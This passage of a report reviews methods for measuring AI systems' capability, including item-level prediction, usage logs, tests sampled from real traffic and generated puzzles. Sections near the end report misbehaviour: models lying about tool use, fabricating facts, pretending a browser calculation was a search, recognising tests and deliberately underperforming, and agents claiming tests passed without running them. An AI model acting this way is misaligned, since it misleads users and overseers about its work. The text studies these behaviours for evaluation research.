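To make the predictions, they trained a statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the ratings and a measure of how hard each answer is to guess. They judged the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item the language model got right received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Perfect predictions would score 1. A benchmark average scores 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives every item the same prediction.

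| Items to predict | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Items from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate language models. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, so the predictions were close to correct for large groups of items, even on an unfamiliar benchmark. They were less good at identifying which items a model would fail. An AUROC of 0.75 means that if one item the model got right is paired with one it got wrong, the prediction favours the wrong item in one of every four pairs.

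Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the data. The 63 tasks in ADeLe leave many combinations of demands untested, and few of its items are hard enough for the strongest models. They expect better coverage to make predictions for new benchmarks as accurate as those for familiar ones, but they haven't shown this. The drop was largest for reasoning models, which lost between 0.05 and 0.11. The best model they tested was OpenAI's o1. The held-out tasks also came from benchmarks, and ADeLe contains few tasks that involve interaction or changing plans, so its predictions could be much less accurate for a month-long project.

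### How irregular the failures are

ADeLe is good evidence that some jaggedness looks irregular only because people sort tasks by subject or by a single idea of difficulty. Rating tasks on several demands separately is enough to distinguish many successes from failures, whereas the general factor can't be used to identify which tasks a given system will fail. Human concepts can still help explain the pattern, since most of the 18 scales come from research on human psychology.

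The irrelevant-text experiment is harder to explain this way. Made-up words don't change the knowledge or reasoning a question requires, yet they repeatably changed the success rates on some questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for features that might predict the changes. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected. Questions the model was already unsure about tended to change more, but the correlation was only 0.21 after correction for shared noise, and the model's uncertainty didn't predict whether the extra text would help or hurt.

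Some failures remain irregular on every scale that researchers have tried. They may still have a discoverable cause, as most of the misclassified boards did in Tsiokos's networks. Until someone finds it, the practical course is to repeat important items in varied wording and contexts and report how often the system fails.

A fixed test set can therefore support probabilistic claims about tasks it doesn't contain, as long as it covers similar combinations of demands. Similarity in the everyday sense is not enough. The evidence is weakest for tasks that combine demands in ways no test has covered, and some of the work people invent for AI systems may be of this kind.

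## Labour and usage data on new tasks that arrive with AI

A test of last year's tasks is a poor guide to a system's usefulness if people now want it to do something else. One premise of the argument against fixed test sets is that what people want from AI keeps changing, partly because using it creates new tasks. Economists studied how technology creates work long before general-purpose AI existed, and AI developers now publish data on what people ask their systems to do.

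### Three kinds of change

A software developer might begin to use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. She then has the new task of checking whether an agent has really finished a job. She still fixes bugs, but by describing them to an agent. She also writes manuals for tools that only three colleagues use, which weren't worth an afternoon of her time before.

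These changes require different revisions to a test. A new task needs new items. A task that people now do differently may need items in a different form, since correcting ten lines of code in a prompt is quite different from tracing a customer's complaint through a large program. When an old task becomes cheap enough to be worth doing, the test may already include it but give it too little weight.

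In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of developers about what AI had made possible for them, 12.4% of responses described new work, such as directing agents, deciding when their output was finished and building what they needed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) divides developers' oversight into setting limits for an agent beforehand, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the results. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) suggests that people who delegate writing or data analysis may have to do similar work, often without an automatic way to check the output.

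Supervising an agent may or may not count as a new task, depending on how finely one describes tasks. One developer in the survey described the role as "a manager of agents", and managers were reviewing other people's work long before AI. The important question for testing is whether success on the old task predicts success on the new one. Someone who is good at reviewing colleagues' code may still miss the mistakes that agents make.

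These are also tasks for people, but the premise is about tasks for AI systems. New human work becomes new AI work when people delegate it to AI. For example, another developer reported "passing designs through AI over and over for review", using different agents and models.

### How economists define new work

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which automation can create new tasks as well as displace old ones. The model arranges tasks along a line from $N-1$ to $N$, in order of people's advantage over machines. Machines do the tasks up to a point $I$, and people do the rest. Automation moves $I$ up. New tasks move $N$ up while the lowest tasks drop out, so the line stays 1 unit long.

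Suppose $N$ is 10 and $I$ is 9.4, so people do 60% of the tasks. If automation raises $I$ to 9.6, their share falls to 40%. If new tasks then raise $N$ to 10.2, people do 60% again. Economists call this return of work to people *reinstatement*.

The model supports the premise that tasks change but not the premise that their number is unbounded. The line stays the same length, but once $N$ has risen by 1, none of the original tasks remain. The model defines a new task only as one that enters at the top of the line, so it can't be used to determine whether reviewing AI-written code is a new task. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) proposes 17 new kinds of job, including AI quality reviewer and agentic system monitor, based on job advertisements and observed use of AI in companies. But the list doesn't show how many people do such work.

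In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier research for treating the set of human tasks as finite and static, which is close to the complaint about benchmarks. They identified new work by finding job titles that had not appeared in earlier editions of the US Census Bureau's index, and linked eight decades of these titles to employment data. They found that most people now work in specialties introduced since 1940. New work emerged in response to technologies that complement what an occupation produces, while innovations that automate tasks slowed its emergence.

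If half of employment had moved into new specialties between 1940 and 2018 at a steady rate, about 0.9% would have moved each year. Testers who redrew their sample every few years could easily keep up with that. But work can change while job titles stay the same. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study led by Autor, which found that US work shifted away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, overwhelmingly within occupations. A secretary who moved from typing letters to managing a database might have kept the same title. A new title can also be a new name for an old job, so counting new titles can either understate or overstate how much work has changed.

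### What European workers report

The largest survey to address the question for AI found no detectable effect. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. The paper dates from April 2026, but most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when 12% of the workers used AI in their jobs.

Interviewers asked workers whether technology had removed some of their tasks and whether it had created new ones. Across the whole sample, 34% reported new tasks. AI users were 10 percentage points more likely to report new tasks than similar workers who didn't use AI, and 13 points more likely to report that tasks had disappeared. These differences don't establish that AI caused either change, because people whose jobs were already changing may have been quicker to adopt it.

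Henseke therefore grouped workers who used computers into 344 combinations of occupation and country, and predicted AI use in each group from how well AI suited the occupation and how common AI was in the rest of that country's workforce. If AI creates tasks, workers in groups with higher predicted use should report more new tasks than their occupation and country alone would explain.

The estimate was 0.10, meaning that 10 more AI users per hundred workers would lead to one more worker reporting new tasks. The 95% interval is wide, running from about two fewer workers to four more. If AI had caused the entire 10-point difference between users and non-users, the expected effect would also be 0.10. Two other versions of the calculation gave 0.07 and almost exactly zero. The survey therefore provides no good evidence that AI was creating tasks in 2024, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

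Other studies that Henseke cites point to small effects at that stage. In a Danish study, about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks arising from AI, and 17% did in workplaces where employers actively promoted its use. In an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, workers spent less time on email but did not change the number or mix of their tasks. AI use at work has since grown, from 26% of US workers in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. The European interviews also took place before coding agents were widely used, so they can't show how much new work agents have created.

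### What people ask AI systems to do

Usage records are closer to what testers need, because they cover requests to AI systems instead of changes in people's jobs. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on conversations with its Claude models. In the first edition, Handa and colleagues had software match each of a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to an occupational task. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 37.2%. Anthropic (2026) put the figure at 35% for February 2026 in the March edition of the index, so the largest category had almost the same share a year later. Other parts of the mix moved more quickly:

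| Share of conversations on Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Work (the remainder) | 46% | 46% |

Most of Anthropic's explanations for the seven-point shift in three months don't involve new tasks. Students in some countries were on winter break, and new customers brought more casual requests, such as questions about sports results. Programmers were also moving from the chat website to tools that connect to Claude directly. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier sample.

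Some of the change in usage is cyclical. Anthropic (2026) found in the June edition that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a larger swing than the three-month change. Requests about tax were eight times as common on the day before the US tax deadline as on an average day in May. A test sampled from one day's requests could therefore be badly unrepresentative even if no new tasks appeared.

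*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, found that US use of Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, became more varied between January and September 2024. A language model classified about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations under 332 kinds of work activity, labelling what the user wanted to achieve separately from what the chatbot did. The number of kinds of user goal needed to cover 75% of activity rose from 20 in the first month to 28 in the last.

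The separate labels matter for testing because the two sets of activities had nothing in common in 40% of conversations. Someone who wants to repair a machine might ask the chatbot to explain a manual, and a test of repair work would not measure how well it does that. But the labels are imprecise. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.40 between the language model and human raters, compared with 0.51 between human raters. Every label also came from a list fixed in advance, so the increase from 20 to 28 could reflect wider use of known activities but not the appearance of new ones.

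### What a list of tasks leaves out

Both companies' studies use O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*). The workplace test GDPval also starts from existing jobs.

Suppose someone asks Claude to find out why two other AI agents keep undoing each other's changes. The closest entry in O*NET may be correcting errors in software. Anthropic's method would then count the conversation as software debugging, and the totals would not show that the task was new.

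Anthropic found that almost all the February tasks had appeared before, but it counted a task as "novel" only if it matched an O*NET entry that no earlier sample had matched. People could therefore bring Claude thousands of tasks that did not exist in 2024 without producing a novel entry. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that static job descriptions cannot account for entirely new tasks or jobs.

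The Department of Labor updates O*NET quarterly, so its list of tasks can grow. Someone still has to notice a task before adding it, and then decide how much weight to give it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use massage therapists to show how much the weighting matters. By one common weighting, AI could help with 44% of the therapists' listed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take up only an estimated 16% of their working time.

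A later measure based on Claude data is even less able to detect change. Mouchel and colleagues explain that it counts a task only if Claude performed it at least 100 times in the sample and GPT-4 rated it in 2023 as a task AI could speed up. Any task without that rating scores zero, however often people now use Claude for it.

Analysts can avoid relying on O*NET's task list by grouping similar conversations and describing each group afterwards. Handa and colleagues say their software can detect emerging kinds of work this way. In the June edition, Anthropic used groups of similar requests to compare weekdays with weekends, and AI agent design was among the programming topics that grew most at weekends. This work exists only because of AI, but an analyst using O*NET alone might have filed it under ordinary software development.

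### When test scores rise and success in use falls

Suppose a system succeeds at 80% of what people ask of it, and a fixed test drawn from those requests gives the same figure. A year later, a new version succeeds at 85% of the old tasks. But 40% of use has moved to new tasks, such as supervising other agents, at which it succeeds only 40% of the time. Its success rate in use is

$$0.6 \times 85\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 67\%$$

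The fixed test shows a gain of 5 points, while success in use has fallen by 13.

A much smaller shift would cancel the gain. If $w$ is the share of use that has moved to new tasks, success in use is $85 - 45w$ per cent, which equals the original 80% when $w$ is one-ninth, or about 11%. If the share is larger, the test score rises while the success rate in use falls.

The new version is 5 points better than the old one at the old work. If the old version would have managed only 20% of the new tasks, its success rate on the new mix would have been 56%, which is 11 points below the new version's. People may have brought harder tasks because the system had improved. The fixed test correctly shows progress, but a company that expected 85% of its staff's requests to succeed would be badly disappointed.

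### Redrawing the sample

When the tasks change, testers can draw a new sample of them, perhaps from usage logs. Each score then needs a date, as an opinion poll does.

Some changes in use don't require new test items. When use shifts from coursework to personal requests, testers can give more weight to the personal requests they have already scored. In Claude's case, this shift involved 7% of conversations. If Claude's success rate were 20 percentage points higher on coursework than on personal requests, and neither rate changed, the shift would lower its overall success rate by 1.4 points.

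*What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) found that 5% of tasks accounted for 59% of interactions in Anthropic's early data. Testers could therefore keep up with much of current use by resampling those tasks often and the rest less often.

Reweighting can't correct for tasks that are missing from the sample. Suppose testers will accept an error of 3 points and, as in the example, the system's success rate is 45 points lower on new tasks. Then the error exceeds that limit once more than 3/45 of use, or 6.7%, has moved to new tasks. If testers need three months to draw, grade and publish a sample, a shift of more than about 2.2% of use per month would make the score too inaccurate by the time they published it. If buyers also relied on the score for the next nine months, the most use that could shift would be about 0.6% per month.

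Redrawing the sample does not solve the problem above these rates unless testers can work faster or predict how use will change. The limits are higher if the system does nearly as well on the new tasks as on the old ones, because omitting the new tasks from the sample then matters less.

No study described here measures the share of use moving to new tasks, so it isn't clear how close AI is to these limits. The 12.4% figure for developers is a share of survey responses and the 8% for Denmark is a share of users, so neither measures the amount of work involved. Claude's usage mix changed by about 2.3 percentage points a month, but the change was between familiar categories and partly seasonal.

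Redrawing the sample also makes it harder to compare results over time. If the old version of a system scores 80% on one sample and the new version scores 67% on the next, the system may have got worse or the tasks may have got harder. To find out, testers have to run the old version on the new sample too. If it scores 56%, the new tasks are harder and the new version does better on them. The extra run adds to the cost and is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old version.

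Sampling error is also larger for a comparison of scores from two separate samples. With 2,050 random items in each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence margin of 3 points for one score and about 4.2 points for the difference. Reducing the second margin to 3 points would take about 4,100 items per sample. Testers can keep some old items in the new sample to measure progress on familiar tasks, although developers may have trained on them since.

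Changes in method also make editions harder to compare. In its June edition, Anthropic replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a new classifier, because many Claude sessions had become long agent tasks rather than chats. Continuous sampling gives a fuller picture of current use, but some differences from earlier editions may come from the new method. Anthropic expects that classifying Claude's work will remain "a moving target", partly because AI systems may increasingly deal with one another in ways that people and simple classifiers can't follow.

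## Tests sampled from real use

Nobody has a list of everything people could ask a general-purpose system to do, but a company that runs one has a log of what its users have asked. Testers can use that log as a sampling frame for the company's own service. Each kind of task is weighted by its share of requests, so one that makes up 5% of requests counts for 5% of the score. If testers draw requests from the log at random, about 2,050 are enough to estimate the system's success rate to within 3 percentage points.

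Suppose a company wants to know how well a new model would serve the users of its assistant. Its testers would:

1. collect the log of requests, with any attached files and earlier messages;
2. leave out users who haven't agreed to this use, and delete names and other private details;
3. draw a sample;
4. rebuild the setting of each request, such as the folder of files the user was working in;
5. run the new model;
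6. grade the results;
7. weight the grades by each kind of task's share of use.

### From chat logs to agent tasks

Researchers outside the companies could build tests from real use once two large collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, became public. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the early tests built from such logs. WildBench picked 1,024 challenging tasks from more than a million logged chats and scored answers against a checklist for each task. Arena-Hard automated the selection, using software to search WildChat and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, for hard, open-ended prompts. It also measured how well the resulting set separated one model from another.

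Those items came from real use, but hard prompts were more common among them than in real use. Hard prompts are good for ranking strong models, but the success rate on them is probably lower than the rate users experience, and nobody can correct for this without knowing how common such prompts are. Both tests also graded a single written answer. Newer tests use the logs of agents, whose work depends on files and tools as well as the wording of a request.

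### Drawing the sample

A random sample of real requests preserves both the mix of tasks and the repetition. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built for the company T-Tech from about 100,000 requests that its internal applications made in one month. Many of the requests came from templates in which only a few words change. A random sample matched each application's share of requests almost exactly but was full of near-duplicates. Picking the most varied requests removed the duplicates but badly distorted the shares.

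Tsymboi and colleagues compromise by grouping requests by template and giving each template a number of items proportional to the square root of its use. A template used 100 times as often as another gets only ten times as many items. Testers could undo this with weights if they knew each request's chance of selection, but those chances are unknown because Tsymboi and colleagues pick the requests within each template that differ most from one another. The duplicates do no harm when estimating average service, because a template that accounts for half of all requests should also account for half of the score.

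Weighting also matters when testers deliberately include extra items of rare kinds. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a score that weights each category's success rate by its share of use. Suppose creating files makes up 80% of use but only half of the items, and a system succeeds at 70% of the file-creation items and 40% of the others. Its plain average is 55%, but its weighted score is 64%.

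### Tasks that a program can score

Lv and colleagues took their tasks from the logs of OpenClaw, an agent that edits files, runs commands and searches through software projects. They started with 450,766 model calls from 110,170 sessions and ended with 281 tasks. For each task they rebuilt the user's workspace, rewrote the request so that it made sense without the earlier conversation, and wrote a program to check the result (for example, that a file exists and has the right contents). Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 14 models, solved 65.8% of the tasks.

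They removed any task that needed subjective or aesthetic judgement, and were more likely to drop or simplify tasks that depended on private services or files they could not release. They then compared the final set with the 76,155 sessions in which the agent had used tools. The mix of task types and the numbers of user messages, available tools and tool calls were all very close to those in the original sessions.

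None of those measures shows whether a result was easy to check. "Convert this table to another format" and "make this report more persuasive" might both count as creating a file, but a program can score only the first. Of 6,995 sessions that had passed a quality screen, 1,735 dropped out at the scorer-building stage. If the 281 tasks are typical of the sessions that remained, Opus 4.7's success rate on all 6,995 could be anywhere from 49% to 74%, depending on how it would do on the 1,735 that dropped out. The quality screen had already cut 40,713 sessions to 6,995. Some of the dropped sessions were unsafe or too poor to test, but if all of them had been proper requests, the range would be 9% to 96%.

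### Tasks left to judges

Brueckner and colleagues avoided most of this loss by not requiring a correct answer. They drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, a service that runs scientific work for its users, and kept each session's first message verbatim, with its attachments. They dropped 22 sessions because at least one model refused the request. Nine models worked on the other 178, and three language models judged the results after opening the files each run produced.

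The judges largely agreed on how the nine models ranked, but not on how good the work was. The strictest judge considered 22.2% of the runs fully successful, and the most lenient 48.9%. Under the rubric, a score of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. Two judges gave two models average scores above 8, and the third gave no model an average that high. No human scored any run, so nobody knows which judge's scores were closest to those a scientist would give.

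Even the ranking was uncertain at the top. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 8.04, but it was also one of the three judges and the only one to rank itself first. The other two ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

Testers who insist on automatic scoring get a fairly exact result on a reduced set of tasks, while those who keep the full set get a less exact one because the success rate depends on the judge. Tsymboi and colleagues show that better grading can narrow this gap. When a single judging method covered every kind of request, its chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.62. Agreement rose to 0.85 after they gave the judge verified reference answers for classifying text and extracting information, which made up about 63% of traffic, and used checklists for open-ended work. This approach takes effort for each kind of task, and a new kind of request needs a new method.

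Brueckner and colleagues kept each request intact, but they discarded every later message from the user and ran the models without the databases and scientific tools that K-Dense Web provides. Their scores therefore don't measure the service that K-Dense's users receive.

### Forecasting a release from earlier conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether old conversations can predict how a new model will behave. The researchers cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, inventing facts or lying about tool use. The rate of misbehaviour in these simulated replies was the forecast. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations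 with the new model.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. Its forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining traffic.

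The tests on earlier releases were retrospective, and only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set of these forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The simulation was good at predicting large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Of the misbehaviour rates that both methods covered, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7.

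The simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average accuracy was no better. Those 11 included 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially and only 3 of the 9 whose rates didn't. The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
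|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast, and the forecast also got the direction of change wrong.

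To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the rate when model $A$ answers conversations from model $B$'s deployment, and $r(A)$ the rate when $A$ is in actual use. Then

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the effect of simulating the setting, where tools in particular may not respond as they do in ChatGPT. The largest errors came mostly from the second factor. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Old requests were a fairly good substitute for new ones over these few months, and the main difficulty was reproducing the setting.

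### What carries over to capability

The same method could forecast how often a new model will succeed, if testers graded success instead of misbehaviour. Because successes are common, testers would need only a few thousand replies to measure the success rate, rather than the hundreds of thousands needed to measure something that happens 10 times in 100,000.

Like real conversations, simulated ones have the further advantage of being harder to recognise as tests. Models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one, including by deliberately doing badly. When GPT-5.2 classified records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

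The reported accuracy does not carry over to success rates. A forecast that is off by a factor of two may still be useful for a rare misbehaviour, but a forecast of a 40% success rate would be useless if the true rate were 80%. Success is also harder to grade, because a reader can often see from a reply that it is abusive but may need the right answer to see that a calculation is wrong. Finally, the method covers only the next reply, whereas an agent's success may depend on hundreds of steps.

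Williams and colleagues made some progress on long tasks using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. A language model with access to the original code and past tool responses simulated the agent's tools. Another model, asked to tell real endings from simulated ones, mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Convincing tool responses are necessary for a capability forecast, but this experiment didn't test whether agents succeed as often in simulation as in actual use.

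The excluded traffic could matter more for capability, too. On K-Dense Web, 70% of the sampled requests came with files. Runs with files were rated fully successful by a majority of judges 36% of the time, compared with 51% for runs without files. A forecast that left out attachments, as OpenAI's did, could be too optimistic for users who rely on them.

### Tests aimed at failures

Many tests aren't meant to resemble ordinary use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing safety, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Measured by shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the user queries. Measured by meaning, the figures were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.055. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, points out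 that the queries represent ordinary use, not real attacks, which the two tests may resemble much more closely.

A test of resistance to attack can therefore differ from real use without being flawed, but its failure rate does not estimate the failure rate in use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of OpenAI's challenging prompts on harassment, while harassment occurred in 0.063% of its replies in actual use, a rate about 330 times lower.

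Logs can also supply such tests. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 252,557 agent sessions for moments when the agent was about to do something undesirable, such as claiming that a test had passed without running it. It then gave nine models the same situations and graded their next steps, which were acceptable 26.7% of the time on average. The situations all came from real use, but they were selected because another agent had gone wrong in them. The results therefore help developers find weaknesses but don't estimate how well agents perform on average.

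### Requests that never reach the log

People tend to ask for what they expect to work, so a log of their requests can contain too few of the tasks that a system does badly. None of these studies measures how many requests users hold back.

Suppose an office wants to give an AI system 100 summaries and 100 budget forecasts a week. The system gets 90% of the summaries right but only 20% of the forecasts, so staff soon send it only 20 forecasts a week. Its success rate on logged requests is 94 out of 120, or 78%. On all 200 tasks, it would have been 55%. A new model then gets 90% right on both kinds of task. A test drawn from the log shows a gain of 12 points, but the gain on all 200 tasks is 35 points. The test understates the improvement because staff had cut back on forecasts, the task that improved most.

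Logs still contain many failures. The best model on the OpenClaw tasks failed about a third of them, and on 22 of the 178 scientific requests, no model satisfied a majority of judges. Failures can be overrepresented, since a user whose request fails may send it again. Lv and colleagues removed repeated attempts at the same task from their log, which guards against this. Any particular log may therefore overrepresent or underrepresent failures. Asking users what they have given up on would help measure this bias.

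### Old logs and private logs

A log also lags behind the system it is meant to test, because people wrote the requests for an earlier model. The lag may be tolerable when models change gradually. Lv and colleagues compared their tasks with later OpenClaw sessions, none of which had supplied any of the tasks. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes of tasks) to 1 (nothing in common), their tasks were 0.12 away from the later sessions, while SWE-bench, a well-known test of repairing public software, was 0.64 away. However, the task categories used in the comparison had been designed around OpenClaw.

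WildChat allows a comparison over a longer period. It contains chats from people who received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. When Williams and colleagues used these conversations to forecast misbehaviour in the GPT-5 series, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The old requests were still informative, but Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden expansion in what models can do. For example, if a new model could run a project for a month, older conversations would include few requests for such work.

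Testers can update the sample, but this can be slow. The later period of OpenClaw use supplied 11,638 sessions with tools but only 34 finished tasks. Even if those 34 were a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

Most outsiders can't sample real use, because companies own the logs and have good reasons to keep them private. K-Dense will not release its test items, which are its users' material, so nobody outside the company can run another model on them. Those users had accepted terms that allow such research but had not individually agreed to take part. Lv and colleagues released their tasks, but all the sessions came from employees of one organisation. An outsider could weight a test using published shares of use, such as those in Anthropic's Economic Index, but would have to get the test items elsewhere.

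### Rare tasks

If one request in 10,000 is for a certain task, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 requests contains no example of it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

Kaur uses this calculation for rare harms, but it applies to any rare request. If a task appears once in 10,000 requests, testers would need to sample nearly 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A random sample of 281 would have less than a 3% chance of including it. One example is too few to estimate a success rate, and collecting a hundred would take about a million requests.

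A random sample of requests can miss many tasks and still give the company a good estimate of its users' average success rate. Suppose half of all use consists of 5,000 different tasks, each making up one request in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 requests would miss about 1,840 of these tasks. Yet about half of the sample would still consist of such tasks, and the ones that appeared would represent the ones that didn't. The company would learn nothing directly about the missing tasks.

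This is a serious limitation when a single failure could be catastrophic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failure is more likely, then weighting the results to correct for this. The method works only if testers have some idea which conversations those are and the log contains them.

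### Average service and what a system could do

A representative sample of real requests supports a claim such as "this model would have completed about 80% of the requests our users made in March". A company choosing an assistant for the same users may need to know little more than this, provided its testers reproduced the conditions of use and can justify their grading.

The claim is about a success rate under ordinary conditions, which can differ from what a system can do when someone tries harder. On the OpenClaw tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro came fourth, with an average success rate of 59.8%. Given three attempts, it solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once, the most of any of the 14 models. It led Claude Opus 4.7 on that measure by only about three tasks, so the two are best treated as tied. Their average success rates were six points apart, which would have suggested a difference in ability,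 but the gap largely disappeared with repeated attempts.

Success on a logged request shows that a system can do that task at least once, but the log provides no evidence about whether it can do tasks that users didn't request. Few office workers ask an assistant to break into a computer network, so a safety team can't use a sample of their requests to find out whether the assistant could do it.

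For one service over one period, usage logs supply the list of tasks and the weights that critics of fixed test sets say are missing. They can do the same for general capability only if it means average success at what people already ask for. If it means success at whatever people may ask next, measuring it requires tasks that aren't in any log yet.

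## Tests that generate or select their own items

Testers can use a computer program to write tasks that appear in no log. Other tests select each item based on the system's earlier answers, or use challenges set by human or AI opponents. These designs depart from premise 3 of the argument against fixed test sets, because two systems can get different items. They help measure general capability only if they include kinds of task that the test's author didn't specify. Otherwise they sample the author's own kinds of task more thoroughly.

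### One rule, endless items

*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A system sees pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid shows the first after some change. It has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one family of items, the rule moves an object. A program called the *generator* draws the starting grid, and its settings include the direction of the move (five options) and the distance (1 to 30 cells). A second program, the *solver*, makes the move to produce the correct answer.

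Direction and distance alone give 150 combinations. Adding a choice of nine colours and 100 starting positions would raise that to 135,000, and if the grid could grow indefinitely, the number of items would be unlimited. This method, called *procedural generation*, gives testers the sampling frame that most benchmarks lack, because the program selects every item with a known probability. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies. Testers can also draw new items whenever they suspect a developer has trained on the old ones.

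But a million of these items would all test moving an object in a straight line. They would measure that skill very precisely but would not directly measure rotating an object, for which Yang and colleagues wrote other generators. Even a generator with unlimited outputs covers only one family of tasks, and its author decides what that family includes.

### Forty-four families of puzzles

In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate problems for 44 kinds of task. Twenty-nine are easy, such as adding or sorting numbers, and five involve continuing number sequences. The ten hard ones include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The arithmetic generator draws lists of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The Hanoi generator varies the number of disks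 (from 3 to 12), the peg labels and the starting position. Other programs check the answers and accept any valid solution.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Most models were tested on 1,000 items of each kind, which gives a 95% confidence margin of about 4.3 percentage points under Hoeffding's inequality. Commercial models were tested on only 100 of each kind, for a margin of 13.6 points. GPT-5, whose results include runs with tools, had the highest score on the hard tasks, at 71.7%, and scored 97.3% on the easy ones.

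Success rates often fell sharply as puzzles got bigger. Models that solved 80–90% of 4×4 Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of the usual 9×9 ones. An average over both sizes therefore depends heavily on the mix. A model that solves 85% of the small puzzles and 10% of the large ones would score 66% if three quarters of the items were small and 29% if one quarter were. The generator can produce any number of puzzles of each size, but someone still has to choose the mix. BeyondBench also limits the size of its puzzles according to how much text a model can produce, so models with different limits may get different mixes.

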